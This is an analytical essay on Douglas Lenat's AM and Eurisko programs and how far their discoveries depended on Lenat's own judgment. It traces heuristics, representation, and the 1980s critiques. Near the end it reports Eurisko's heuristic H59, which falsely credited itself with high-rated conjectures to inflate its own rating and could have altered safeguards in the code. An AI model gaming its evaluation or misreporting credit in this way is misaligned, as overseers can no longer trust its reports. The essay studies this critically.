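# How much Lenat's own judgment contributed to the discoveries of AM and Eurisko

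## AM, Eurisko and the question of who judged their results

AM and Eurisko were computer programs that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) wrote between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, mostly at Stanford University. He designed them to make discoveries rather than solve problems set for them. Each program generated new ideas, rated them, and built further ideas on the highly rated ones. AM started from elementary set theory and arrived at prime numbers. Eurisko applied the same method to several other fields and to its own rules of thumb. It is best known for designing the fleets of imaginary warships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982.

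In *EURISKO* (1983), his main paper on the program, Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, since he had gone through its rules each morning and thrown out the ones he thought bad. The journalist George Johnson quoted that split soon afterwards, although the title of his article, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), suggests more independence. Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article, excerpted in the blog post *When Underdogs Break the Rules*, presented Eurisko itself as the contestant, an underdog that "knew nothing but the rule book".

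These versions disagree about whether Eurisko could tell good ideas from bad ones or Lenat had to do it. If Eurisko could, Lenat had built a program that improved itself. Otherwise, he had built one that produced many suggestions for him to judge, which would still be useful but a much smaller achievement.

### How AM worked

AM grew out of Lenat's disappointment with an earlier program, Beings, which he wrote after coming to Stanford in 1972. In Beings, about a hundred pieces of code imitated experts writing software together. Lenat scripted the conversation those experts would need to write one well-known program, and gave each piece exactly the facts its lines required. Beings produced that program but could do nothing else. The trouble, he told Johnson, was that "knowing where you want to go, makes it too easy to get there". Mathematical research appealed to him because it has no fixed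 target. He would write down in advance whatever knowledge could reasonably guide a researcher, then let the program run on its own and see what it produced.

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that began with 115 concepts, among them set, union and equality, but not number or proof. Each concept was a data structure with about 25 named slots (the thesis calls them facets), such as Definitions, Examples, Generalizations and Conjectures. One slot, Worth, held the program's estimate of the concept's value, from 0 to 1000. Prime Numbers had a Worth of 800 after AM had created and explored it. Most slots started blank. AM worked only by picking a slot of some concept and trying to fill it, and it often created new concepts in the process.

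Lenat wrote the 242 heuristics, or if-then rules of thumb, that guided AM. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda, the ranked list from which AM picked what to do next. One heuristic was roughly that if AM found very few examples of X, it should add the task "generalize X" and give the reason that a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. AM stored the reasons with each task, and together they determined its priority. AM took the top task, gathered the heuristics stored with the relevant concept and with its generalizations, ran them, and went back to the agenda.

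Through this loop, AM got from equality to numbers. A general-purpose heuristic had it look for examples of equal sets by testing random pairs of objects. Hardly any pair passed, so the rule about rare examples led AM to try looser versions of equality, one of which amounted to "has the same length as". Much later in the run, after AM had defined multiplication and divisors, a heuristic that favours extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had two divisors. AM raised its rating of two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. The user then typed an instruction to call them "Primes".

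### What Eurisko changed

As AM moved away from sets, the share of its new concepts that Lenat judged worth having fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent, according to Johnson. Lenat thought this happened because AM kept producing new concepts but no new heuristics, so it was exploring number theory with rules written for sets.

Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, presented recoding the heuristics as the solution. AM's heuristics were blocks of code in the programming language Lisp, but Eurisko's would be full concepts with their own slots, so the rules that created and modified concepts could also create and modify heuristics. Eurisko's concepts are called units. Each heuristic is a unit, and other units describe each kind of slot and the control loop.

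That loop has three phases, which Lenat called select, execute and post-mortem, and it runs at three levels. Eurisko selects a topic, such as number theory or games, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a heuristic to run for that task. After a task it records how long the work took and how many rules succeeded, and checks whether the reasons for the task still hold. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

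### Dates and reported results

AM's agenda dates from 1975 and the thesis from July 1976, and Lenat conceived Eurisko that same year. By April 1977 he was at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the address on a draft by Lenat and Harris (1977), *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*. In 1978 he began work there with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon on reducing AM's heuristics to fifty more general ones, and he returned to Stanford the same year. On 4 June 1981 he typed in Eurisko's description of one of the war game's weapons. The fleet won in San Mateo, California, a month later, and a redesigned fleet won in Maryland in July 1982. The main Eurisko paper appeared in 1983, as did Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Ritchie and Hanna's *AM*, a critique published in August 1984, held that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance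 were somewhat obscure.

Lenat reported that AM rediscovered natural numbers, the arithmetic operations, primes, unique factorization into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). AM could not prove anything. When given some geometry to start from, it also rediscovered parallel lines and similar triangles. Lenat wrote that it had found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. In his thesis, he reported that AM defined about 200 new concepts, of which he considered 130 acceptable and about two dozen significant. In the 1979 article, the total was about 300, half of them well known to mathematicians.

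Eurisko worked in eight fields. Besides the tournament wins, Lenat reported a compact three-dimensional circuit element that computes two logical functions at once, a small bug found in the Lisp system it ran on, and new heuristics and kinds of slot. Lenat himself judged that only fleet design and chip design had yielded both valuable new concepts and useful new heuristics.

### Performance signals and grounded signals

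A performance signal is whatever a program, or the person running it, uses to judge that one result or modification is better than another. When a cook tastes two versions of a sauce and keeps the nicer one, the signal is entirely the cook's opinion. A grounded signal is a performance signal determined by something outside the program's own opinion, such as a won battle, a measured running time or a checked proof.

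AM could test, more or less, whether a conjecture was true, but it had no test of whether one was valuable. Looking at the ways of writing 12 as a product, it generated 13 conjectures about factorization in general and tested them on its 26 worked examples. Two survived, and the examples determined which, whatever Worth any concept had. But no example could settle whether those two were worth having, and for that AM had only the heuristics Lenat had given it. Lenat openly acknowledged that AM had no winning or losing behaviour, and in a footnote to his thesis he asked "Acceptable to whom?" about calling it "acceptable" for AM never to have left set theory.

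In Eurisko, one unit could hold both sorts of signal. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had a Worth slot for how useful such guns were on ships. Its value fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them lost simulated battles. A separate slot, MyWorth, recorded how useful the unit had been to Eurisko as a piece of data. Its value fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons, with little result. The Worth figure was grounded in battle results, at least as far as the simulation followed the game's real rules. MyWorth reflected measurable quantities such as processor time used, but also how many "interesting" analogies the unit had led to, and Eurisko's own rules determined what was interesting.

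A program that modifies itself needs a performance signal because most modifications make it worse. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is likely to produce an error. He had made Eurisko's control loop a set of units so that the program could rewrite it, and the rewriting always led to bugs. A useless concept wastes some time, but a useless heuristic does more harm because it keeps producing useless concepts, and perhaps more useless heuristics, until something removes it. The program can also modify the rules it uses for rating, so a signal based only on its own ratings can drift as the program changes. A signal grounded in something outside the program doesn't drift in that way, though it may measure the wrong thing.

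One of Eurisko's smaller projects suggests that fast progress takes more than a good signal. In a simulation of biological evolution, artificial animals competed and the fittest reproduced. With random mutation the population hardly improved, even though survival was a good signal of fitness. Progress became rapid once Eurisko used the record of earlier improvements to guide the mutations. If animals that gained from a change in one trait also tended to show a change in another, later mutations altered both together. Lenat gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

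When no experiment or simulation is available, a person can supply the feedback instead. Lenat allowed for this in his list of conditions for automated discovery, writing that a connection to a human expert could sometimes replace the outside world, though never quite as well. The person's judgment then becomes part of whatever the program achieves.

### Five points at which a person can supply judgment

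Lenat could have contributed his judgment by writing the criteria beforehand, reworking the program between runs, steering a run, selecting among outputs, or interpreting results afterwards. A single split like 60/40 does not show which of these the human share came from.

Before AM ran, Lenat chose its starting concepts and wrote its heuristics, including the criteria for estimating how interesting a concept is. He thought it unfair to add a heuristic that could guide only one discovery, which would be the crudest way to plant an answer. But he noted that if the author already knows a result, the heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge", so he would count an idea as new only if neither the author nor the user had known it. By 1983 he attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the concept of a bag (a collection in which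 repeats count), and bags are the natural way to represent what arithmetic operates on.

Reworking the program is easier to overlook, because the person doesn't intervene during a run. AM used to switch back and forth between topics because it always chose the task with the highest priority. Most people who watched it disliked this, so Lenat gave a bonus to tasks that resembled the last one. Eurisko was reworked for years. The first attempts to let heuristics modify one another gave terrible results "time after time". Lenat and his colleagues kept inventing new kinds of slot and dividing each heuristic among them, until the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and a high percentage of the new heuristics began to turn out well. Eurisko eventually took some part in defining slots, but for much of that time a person read the bad output and decided what to change next.

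Steering means intervening while the program runs. A user could interrupt AM and tell it, on a scale of one to ten, how much more interesting sets were than numbers. Lenat estimated that good steering made AM two or three times faster, but said that every discovery in the thesis came from "totally unguided runs". If so, steering explains none of AM's reported results. Lenat did steer Eurisko, at least in the choice of subject, when he started the fleet-design work by pointing at the Games topic with a cursor.

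Selecting among a program's outputs can change how the program looks to readers or what it does next. The sample session in the thesis jumps from task 68 to task 79 because Lenat cut tasks he called "tangential and boring". These cuts affect a reader's impression of AM but did not change AM itself, and an appendix prints an unedited trace. With Eurisko, Lenat culled the heuristics in the morning, and the ones he kept shaped the following night's run.

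The last step is interpretation, when a person says what the output means. Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who partly rebuilt both programs, gave an example from AM in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM had a procedure that turned any two lists of the same size into two identical lists by replacing every element with the symbol T, so a list of three things became (T T T). AM stored the outcome as a special kind of bag, which Lenat named "Numbers". Haase granted that objecting to this might be only a philosophical complaint, since AM went on to define addition and multiplication over those bags much as if it had understood them. But he also found that the procedure could do nothing further with its own output, and AM never used the procedure again.

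Sometimes a human did real mathematics after a run. AM singled out numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat at the time thought much less interesting than primes. He then developed the idea by hand, and wrote that AM's very best examples reached "full fruition only by a human developer".

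## The 1984 dispute over what made AM work

Ritchie and Hanna used AM to illustrate a wider complaint about artificial intelligence research. They argued that researchers kept building large, impressive-looking programs without always clearly stating the ideas behind them, so others had no stable base to build on. This complaint matters for judging how much of AM's work Lenat did himself. A reader with an accurate description of the program could trace a discovery back through general heuristics and see that nothing in them pointed at the answer. But if the important steps took place in code that the thesis left out, the reader had to take Lenat's word for what that code contained.

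Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982, almost two years before the critique appeared in print. He wrote that he strongly agreed with its moral and only wished the critics had dissected someone else's program. He answered their detailed questions one by one, but declined to take up their general plea for more scientific standards of reporting. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the article by Lenat and Brown directly after the critique in the same issue. By then Lenat explained AM's success differently, giving the heuristics less credit than he had in his thesis.

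### Differences between the thesis and the code

Many of the critics' questions concerned where AM kept its heuristics and when it ran them. The thesis lists them by concept, which fits its account of AM gathering the rules relevant to its current task. But Lenat explained that he had kept the Suggest rules, which proposed new tasks when a run was stagnating, in one big list, and that AM ran all of them whenever the top task's priority fell below a slowly changing threshold. He had also moved them around from month to month while developing the program.

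Some rules had conditions that seemed to make no sense, such as one that applied only "after trying to" do something else. Lenat answered that AM ran the rules it had gathered in order, then ran them all again, keeping a detailed trace. A rule's condition could therefore depend on whether any other rule had already found anything.

The critics also noticed that the rules for judging how interesting something was should have belonged to the Worth slot, as rules for filling it in. Lenat agreed and said he wished he had thought of it. So the rules that stood in for a mathematician's taste were outside the uniform scheme that was supposed to make AM easy to understand. The critics had correctly guessed how the code worked on several other points. Lenat accepted that his write-up had been sloppy on those points, though he thought it couldn't have been too sloppy if they had worked out the answers.

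A larger discrepancy concerned the number of rules. The thesis lists 242, but Lenat had often written several of them as a single block of code. Three ways of finding examples of a concept might be one block, for instance. He now put the real number at about 150, some of them very big. This makes it harder to say what any one rule contributed, because nobody could remove a listed rule to test whether AM still discovered the concept of number if its code was mixed with the code for other rules.

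Lenat maintained that he had accurately described AM's control structure, a loop of picking a task, gathering rules and running them. The complicated part was inside the rules, which he conceded he had not described in enough detail. I don't think this defence helps him much on the question of his own contribution, because the loop was generic and any knowledge he had supplied about which ideas were promising would have been in the rules.

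The most damaging suspicion concerned steps that the thesis described only briefly, some of which Lenat had called "hacks". Readers could take the word to mean quick, inelegant fixes that nudged AM towards a particular result. Lenat regretted the term. He had meant knowledge about how to write code in Interlisp, the Lisp dialect he used, and he said that none of it was specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming (getting computers to write programs), and AM's ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs was a fundamental source of its power.

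Lenat conceded a good deal in this answer, since he now said that the obscure steps were central to how AM worked. He could refer readers to his two earlier papers on code synthesis, but the thesis itself presented heuristics such as "generalize X" with little explanation of the machinery that turned such advice into a new definition. His assurance that this machinery was neutral shows what he intended, but checking it would require the code itself or an independent attempt to rebuild the program.

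### The step from lists to numbers

Special preparation would have mattered most at the discovery of numbers, because all of AM's later number theory depended on it. According to *Results* (1976), a draft chapter of the thesis, AM first generalized equality into several looser versions, including Same-size and some that were no use. It then used Canonize, the operation that replaced the elements of a list with Ts, to get from Same-size to numbers.

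Canonize takes two tests for comparing pairs, a strict test p and a looser test r. It looks for a function f such that r(x, y) is true exactly when p(f(x), f(y)) is true. If p is equality and r is Same-size, f can replace every element of a list with T, because two lists have the same size exactly when the resulting lists of Ts are equal.

Haase found that Canonize was much narrower in practice than this description, which suggests it should work for any pair of tests in any field. It recognized only a few simple ways of changing a list, such as reordering, deleting or altering its elements, which is why AM had no further use for it after numbers. Lenat himself considered a heuristic unfair if it could guide only one discovery, and Canonize guided only the discovery of numbers.

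That doesn't prove Lenat wrote Canonize with numbers in mind. A programmer who had a general idea and implemented only the first few cases would write much the same code. Haase's evidence is also partly indirect, since he relied on published reports, conversations with Lenat, some hours with Eurisko and his own reconstruction. But whatever Lenat intended, the general description of Canonize overstates AM's part in the step that led to number theory.

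How much this matters depends on how one judges AM. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a draft of the thesis's evaluation chapter, considers judging it by what it produced, by the quality of the path it took, or by the difference between what it started with and what it finally derived. A ready-made procedure for getting from lists to numbers counts against AM by the last standard, because it was part of the starting point.

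Haase's reconstruction also provides some evidence in Lenat's favour. The first version of Cyrano, Haase's own discovery program, stayed close to Lenat's published descriptions, and in 1986 Haase reported that it had duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This would be surprising if AM's results had come mainly from hidden steering. The missing half could reflect undocumented code, or just an unfinished program.

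### Short Lisp programs and useful mathematics

Lenat's new explanation started from the way AM stored definitions. Each concept was organized into slots, but its definition was a single piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. AM made new concepts largely by modifying and combining these pieces of code.

Lenat gave the example of SetOfSets, whose definition checked that an object s was a set and that every member of s was a set. To generalize the concept, AM could substitute List for Set in both places, so that the new code checked for a list whose members were all lists. AM treated this code as defining a concept similar to SetOfSets but more general, without checking that it did. It created an entry for the concept and might later look for examples of it and conjectures about it.

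The substitution required no understanding of sets or lists, but it produced a sensible concept, a list of lists. Changing only one of the two words would also have produced a sensible concept, either a set of lists or a list of sets. Almost every word in the definition names a mathematical idea, so replacing one with the name of a related idea tends to produce another mathematical definition.

In Lisp, a single deletion can turn a test for equality into a test for size. A program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first elements are equal and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. Without the check on the first elements, the program just moves along both lists and succeeds if they end together, so it tests whether they have the same length. Someone who sees only the two concepts, and not the code, might think that getting from equality to size took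 real insight.

Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, and that it did well because so many of them define useful mathematics. Seen this way, he wrote, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". He credited John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and Alonzo Church, whose mathematical theory of functions influenced it. Lenat's own part was to bring Lisp and elementary mathematics together, a choice of subject he described as fortunate.

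This also changed his explanation of why AM's hit rate fell. He had blamed the lack of new heuristics, but now he blamed the length of the definitions. Early ones took a couple of lines of Lisp. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, they grew to half a page, and the same kinds of changes to them produced good results less often.

Lenat listed four things that could have helped AM: new operations for changing definitions, new heuristics to guide those operations, a new set of slots that would make the definitions short again, or a good connection to a human expert. He thought the last two were the most powerful and plausible. Yet he had started Eurisko in 1976 to pursue new heuristics, and did not consider changing the slots until 1979. A human expert would have supplied the judgment that AM lacked, although he thought this less useful in fields too new to have experts.

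Lenat and Brown made the argument more philosophical by asking "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts AM discovered. The program that tests for equal length contains nothing about quantity, but a person who knows arithmetic sees that it is about quantity. Whether it was also about quantity for AM depends on what AM could go on to do with it.

### Why Lenat split the heuristics into many slots

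Eurisko's heuristics lacked the short definitions that had helped AM. Each heuristic had two main slots, If and Then, and many of these contained more than a page of Lisp. Much of that code was housekeeping, such as setting up new units or printing messages. A random change to the housekeeping usually breaks something and rarely produces different advice. The program also couldn't distinguish the housekeeping from the lines that held the advice. This is why Lenat's first attempts to let heuristics modify one another had gone so badly.

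Lenat and his colleagues fixed this by looking through the If and Then slots for things that many rules had in common. For example, many rules printed something just before they finished, so the team created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands there from the Then slots. They could also shorten the commands, because the new slot's definition handled the common details. They did the same for one type of test or action after another until no general If or Then slot remained. This work took about six years and is why the code in each slot became so short.

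Besides shortening the code, dividing it into slots gave Eurisko information about what each slot should contain. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, held a series of calls that created new units and gave them their initial contents, typically by copying from an existing unit with some modifications. This took about ten seconds for each new unit. Lenat reported that Eurisko could make meaningful changes almost all the time with this information, but almost never when the code was a large undivided block. Eurisko succeeded in modifying Lisp functions only when someone had already written them out as units.

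Lenat compared the new language for heuristics to Lisp. McCarthy had built close ties to mathematics into Lisp, and AM benefited from them without any extra work by Lenat. Nobody had designed a comparable language for heuristics, so Lenat and his colleagues had to develop one, "partly by design and partly by evolution". He added that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and its solution remarkably well many years earlier.

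### Whether choosing a representation is a way of judging results

For six years, Lenat's group kept changing the representation because the heuristics were coming out badly, and took better heuristics as a sign that they were on the right track. They were searching for a better representation, using Lenat's opinion of the output to measure progress. Haase similarly wrote that the only measure of whether Eurisko's representation was working was the overall performance of the heuristics that used it.

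I think choosing a representation in this way is a form of evaluation. At the end, Lenat also decided which of the new heuristics counted as good.

Redesigning the slots puts less specific knowledge into the program than culling heuristics does. Creating the ThenFinallyPrint slot adds the knowledge that many rules end by printing something, which has no bearing on warships or prime numbers. Better slots should raise the hit rate for many kinds of heuristics, whereas deleting individual heuristics means choosing between particular results. If Lenat had only redesigned the slots and left Eurisko alone, it would be fair to say that he had built a good tool and that Eurisko had made the discoveries with it.

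Some of the redesign could also be automatic. Lenat's target was roughly two lines of code per slot, which a program can check without human judgment. He gave Eurisko rules for noticing overloaded slots. If one kind of slot had about three times as many entries as the average, Eurisko was to try splitting it. While working on chip design, it split the slot Parts into separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

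It is hard to tell how much of the representation Eurisko produced in this way. Lenat wrote that it rarely formulated new slots for particular subjects. Elsewhere in the same paper, he reported one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics Eurisko found, but he did not say how many of those slots the program created itself. He described the six years of work mostly as something "we" did, with Eurisko contributing later.

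Explaining Eurisko's success by the match between language and subject has a further problem. Lenat worked out his conditions for automated discovery, including the need for a language natural to the subject, from his experience with AM and Eurisko, then used them to explain why the two programs had worked. He called the argument "admittedly circular" and said that only further research could test it. A fair test would be to freeze the slots, start on a new subject and have someone other than Lenat count the good heuristics. Chip design, the most recent subject at the time, was not such a test because a human expert soon had the group describe the circuits at a different level.

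Lenat warned that starting with a representation that already suits the subject makes discovery much easier, and so gives misleading information about how discovery works. He was explaining why AM's arithmetic meant little to him, but the warning applies just as well to Eurisko after the redesign. Epstein makes a similar point about the whole field in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writing that discovery becomes "nearly effortless" with the right representation. If that is true, whoever finds the representation has already done much of the work of discovery.

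### What Haase thought the Lisp explanation left out

Haase agreed with Lenat and Brown about Lisp but thought their explanation was incomplete. By his count, multiplication was one step away from AM's starting definitions and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. In his view, AM's real achievement was that it defined numbers and primes, identified primes as interesting, and used these concepts to build others. For example, it restricted addition to prime numbers, examined the resulting sums, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

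Haase concluded from this that any discovery program must be able to use its own results as raw material. Canonize did not meet this requirement, because it never recorded that it had sorted lists into classes by size. Cyrano's replacement for it turned each class, such as all lists with five elements, into a concept of its own. It also carried operations over from the lists to the classes. Joining a list of two elements to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. Haase expected that Cyrano would later be able to sort the numbers themselves into classes in the same way, which AM's Canonize could not do.

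Haase had found a cleaner way to generate concepts, but he had made less progress on how a program could decide which ones were worth having. Cyrano had one statistical test, which tried a proposed way of sorting things on a random sample and dropped it if the classes overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished anything. Beyond that, Haase wrote in 1987, the program had not advanced far enough to show how to narrow down the possibilities.

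### Dietterich's complaint

Haase praised Lenat for going back to a program's failures, which he thought AI researchers seldom did. He also called Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms careful, and suggested they might be a theorist's objections to an experimentalist.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was less satisfied. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online discussion group, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations that Lenat had given for AM's success and failure. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics and blamed the lack of new ones. Writing with Brown, he credited the representation. In a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, he said that the ultimate limit was the need for an enormous stock of common knowledge. Dietterich wrote that nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously, so more than ten years after AM, the field still did not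 know why it worked. He considered AM a success as a demonstration but a "methodological failure".

Haase and Dietterich seem to have meant different things by following up. Lenat had built a successor and revised his views in light of it. He had also experimented on AM itself. *Results* (1978), a later draft of the same thesis chapter, covers changes to AM's ratings, agenda and starting concepts. But those experiments did not vary the language in which AM wrote its definitions, and the Lisp explanation depends on that language. The obvious experiment would be to give AM's heuristics and starting concepts to a program with a clumsier language and see whether the hit rate fell.

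Dietterich said he was testing his own hypothesis, that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space dense with interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics were not important, because trying every combination would take only polynomially longer, not exponentially longer. He also thought Lisp was not important, because AM very rarely altered the insides of its definitions. He cited as evidence a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie-Mellon, that applied operators by brute force. It found eleven arithmetical operations, from addition and doubling to logarithms and iterated exponentiation, without changing the internal form of the concepts it started with.

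Dietterich presented this as contradicting all of Lenat's explanations, but Lenat had also written that the density of useful concepts appeared crucial. They disagreed about where the density came from. Lenat thought it depended on Lisp as well as on the operations, while Dietterich thought any other language would have worked. They also disagreed about how often AM altered its Lisp definitions, which a count over a full run could have settled. I suspect each was right about some of the discoveries. AM got from equality to Same-size by loosening a definition, but it reached Goldbach's conjecture by combining existing concepts.

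Shen's result is good evidence that a program can reach much of AM's arithmetic without AM's heuristics, but weaker evidence about the rest. The eleven operations do not include primes, and Haase had already argued that AM's operations were the easy part. Dietterich also did not say how many useless operations the search produced along with the eleven, or who chose the eleven to report. If a person chose them, brute force had replaced AM's heuristics for generating ideas but not for judging them.

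Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work apart from Lenat's own had built on AM's apparent breakthrough, and that the program's behaviour had proved hard to replicate or extend.

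## How Eurisko credited its own ideas in mathematics, programming and chip design

Eurisko had much more machinery than Haase's Cyrano for deciding which ideas mattered. It rated heuristics as well as concepts, and when something went well, it tried to identify which earlier rule deserved the credit. This problem, called credit assignment, is hard for people too. For example, a chess player who wins after forty moves often can't say which move won the game.

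Eurisko judged its own ideas better in some subjects than in others. When it changed Lisp code, running the new code soon showed whether it was faster or crashed. In mathematics, it could measure much less of what mattered, so its ratings depended more on rules about what is interesting.

### Ratings and records

Each unit in Eurisko had a Worth, which rated the thing it described, and a MyWorth, which rated the unit itself as a piece of data. Heuristics raised and lowered both as the program ran. One heuristic lowered the Worth of anything whose results had always been numerous and worthless. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) prints another in full, which applied to tests that hardly anything passed, such as AM's test for equal sets. It lowered the test's Worth by 10 per cent and that of stricter versions by 50 per cent, and raised the Worth of looser versions by 20 per cent. Eurisko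 could measure how rarely things passed, but the three percentages were part of the rule, and Lenat gave no evidence that they were better than others.

Eurisko also kept detailed records for each heuristic. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, a 1982 article on chip design by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, includes the records of a heuristic called H65. It had succeeded 12 times, taking 89 seconds on average, and failed once after 16 seconds. Its Worth had risen from 700 to 750.

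A slot called MyCreator held the name of the person, heuristic or task that had made a unit. Other rules could then look for patterns, such as one heuristic whose creations usually turned out badly. But a single name could hide a shared contribution. The unit for a typical chip device lists Lenat as its creator, while another slot records that Eurisko had suggested making it by copying and editing the unit for a typical ship.

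Eurisko updated these records in its post-mortems. After running a single heuristic, it noted only basic facts such as the time and memory used and the units created, so other heuristics had to judge whether those units were any good. After a failed task, it could propose follow-up tasks only if some heuristic recognized what had gone wrong. If those tasks succeeded, the original task moved up the agenda.

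Even reliable evidence could lead Eurisko to credit or blame the wrong thing. Energy guns lost Worth because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. Lenat reported that Eurisko drew a rule from these defeats: avoid having many weapons that can't hit anything at one of the game's ranges. Energy guns had that weakness, but it wasn't the main reason they lost. Lenat still thought the rule was good. The simulated battles had shown that the guns were poor but not why, and a person had to notice that the explanation was wrong.

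Credit assignment worked better when the important quantity was easy to measure. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic, R26, that tended to use a lot of processor time. Eurisko applied R26 to itself and produced a version that ran only when plenty of time was available. The new version gained Worth while the original lost it, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

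Russell Greiner, who helped to build the language in which Eurisko was written, described more ambitious plans in an unpublished draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981). He imagined the program tracing a bad decision back to the rules behind it and giving each rule a "demerit", which would make that rule less persuasive in future. He expected Eurisko to improve itself through internal changes before long, but wrote that for the time being the user was making almost all the significant changes.

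### Why heuristics are expensive to test

Eurisko could test a new concept by looking for examples of it and patterns among them. To test a new heuristic, it had to run the heuristic, which could mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing a concept.

Lenat had deliberately made no distinction between heuristics that worked on concepts and heuristics that worked on other heuristics. Eurisko defined a separate category for the second kind, and kept it because those heuristics usually took much longer to run. Lenat called this unfortunate for his philosophy.

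An experiment Lenat reported in 1981 gives the clearest evidence on how useful Eurisko's ratings of heuristics were. The starting rule was roughly "if something is only occasionally useful, try making more specialized versions of it". The rule was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced 298 new heuristics. Lenat counted two as potentially useful and five as harmful. The other 291 were mostly pointless: 4 were equivalent to the original, 180 did the same thing in fewer situations, and 107 would practically never run.

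Lenat then restarted the program, keeping the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated highest and changing nothing else. This time it produced 39 heuristics from the same rule and worked on 75 tasks instead of 500. Processor time fell from 34 minutes to 9.

But the second run still produced only two potentially useful heuristics. The four rules had made Eurisko better at avoiding pointless ideas but no better at finding good ones. They were also poor at stopping harmful ones, since four of the original five kinds of trouble, or four others like them, still occurred. The harmful share of the output rose from under 2 per cent to about 10 per cent, and Lenat had to write four more rules by hand to block the harmful ideas. The test was also easy, because he reran the same problem that the four rules had come from.

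In the same paper, Lenat wrote that Eurisko had synthesized over 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 that people had added since its development. If the 300 included the 298 from this experiment, nearly all of them were useless.

### H12 and the lesson about AND

The heuristic H12 had succeeded many times. Under another rule, a successful operation was worth generalizing, so Eurisko created a task to find more general versions of H12. Like other heuristics, H12 ran only after passing a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower one for whether it really was. The quick test joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. Eurisko changed AND to OR, so that any one of them was enough.

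The new version passed the quick test much more often than H12 had, but it passed the full test no more often, and the quick test was no faster. It was like a clinic screening for "fever or cough" instead of "fever and cough" and finding no extra cases of the disease. Eurisko detected the failure from its records and deleted the new version.

Eurisko then made several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. Lenat listed three: never replace AND by OR in a heuristic's conditions, never generalize the quick test, and never change the main connective in a slot. Eurisko couldn't tell from one failure which lesson was right, and most were probably too sweeping, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how well they worked. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

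This is the best example of Eurisko assigning credit well. The evidence came from counts and running times, and Lenat described no human intervention. The trial period was sensible because a rule that always forbids a change prevents the program from discovering when the change would work. But Lenat did not print the records, so it is unclear how much evidence supported the two surviving rules.

An earlier account by Lenat describes either a similar case or the same one with different details. In it, Eurisko generalized a rule by dropping the second of two conditions joined by AND. The altered rule then ran when it shouldn't have and flooded the program with new tasks and concepts. Another heuristic, triggered by the sudden increase in unexplored concepts, destroyed the altered rule and added rules against making such a change again. One of these received a high Worth and was among the four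 that Lenat kept for his second run.

### H59 and the rule against machine-made rules

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its Worth soon reached 999, almost the maximum, because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth. Lenat and his colleagues examined H59 with some excitement and at first couldn't see why it rated so highly. They found the reason after monitoring it carefully.

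In 1981, Lenat had described what seems to be the same rule. The rule did no real work. Just before Eurisko assigned credit and blame, it ran quickly through all the new concepts and put its name on any with a high Worth. Lenat noticed it only because its rating kept rising. He remarked that the policy's only fault was that it didn't lead to better results in the long run.

The conjectures that H59 credited to itself could have been as good as their ratings suggested, but the record of who had found them was false. A more accurate test of the conjectures would not have revealed this. Eurisko could have detected the problem by switching H59 off for a while and checking whether fewer good conjectures appeared, but Lenat described no such routine check. People found the problem by reading the rule and watching it run.

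It was hard to stop heuristics from claiming undeserved credit as H59 had, because they had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard written in it. Lenat's solution was to add a small part of the program that the rest could not modify. He did not say exactly what it contained. Protecting the code that calculated credit would not have been enough by itself, because H59 could still have added its name to the list that code used.

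The other failure occurred during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

The rule was roughly right as a generalization, since only two of the 298 heuristics in Lenat's 1981 experiment looked useful. But acting on it would have destroyed those two along with the rest, and with them any chance of improvement. The order of deletion saved Eurisko, not credit assignment. If the rule had been last in the queue, Eurisko would have deleted all the other machine-made heuristics before reaching it.

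### Mathematics

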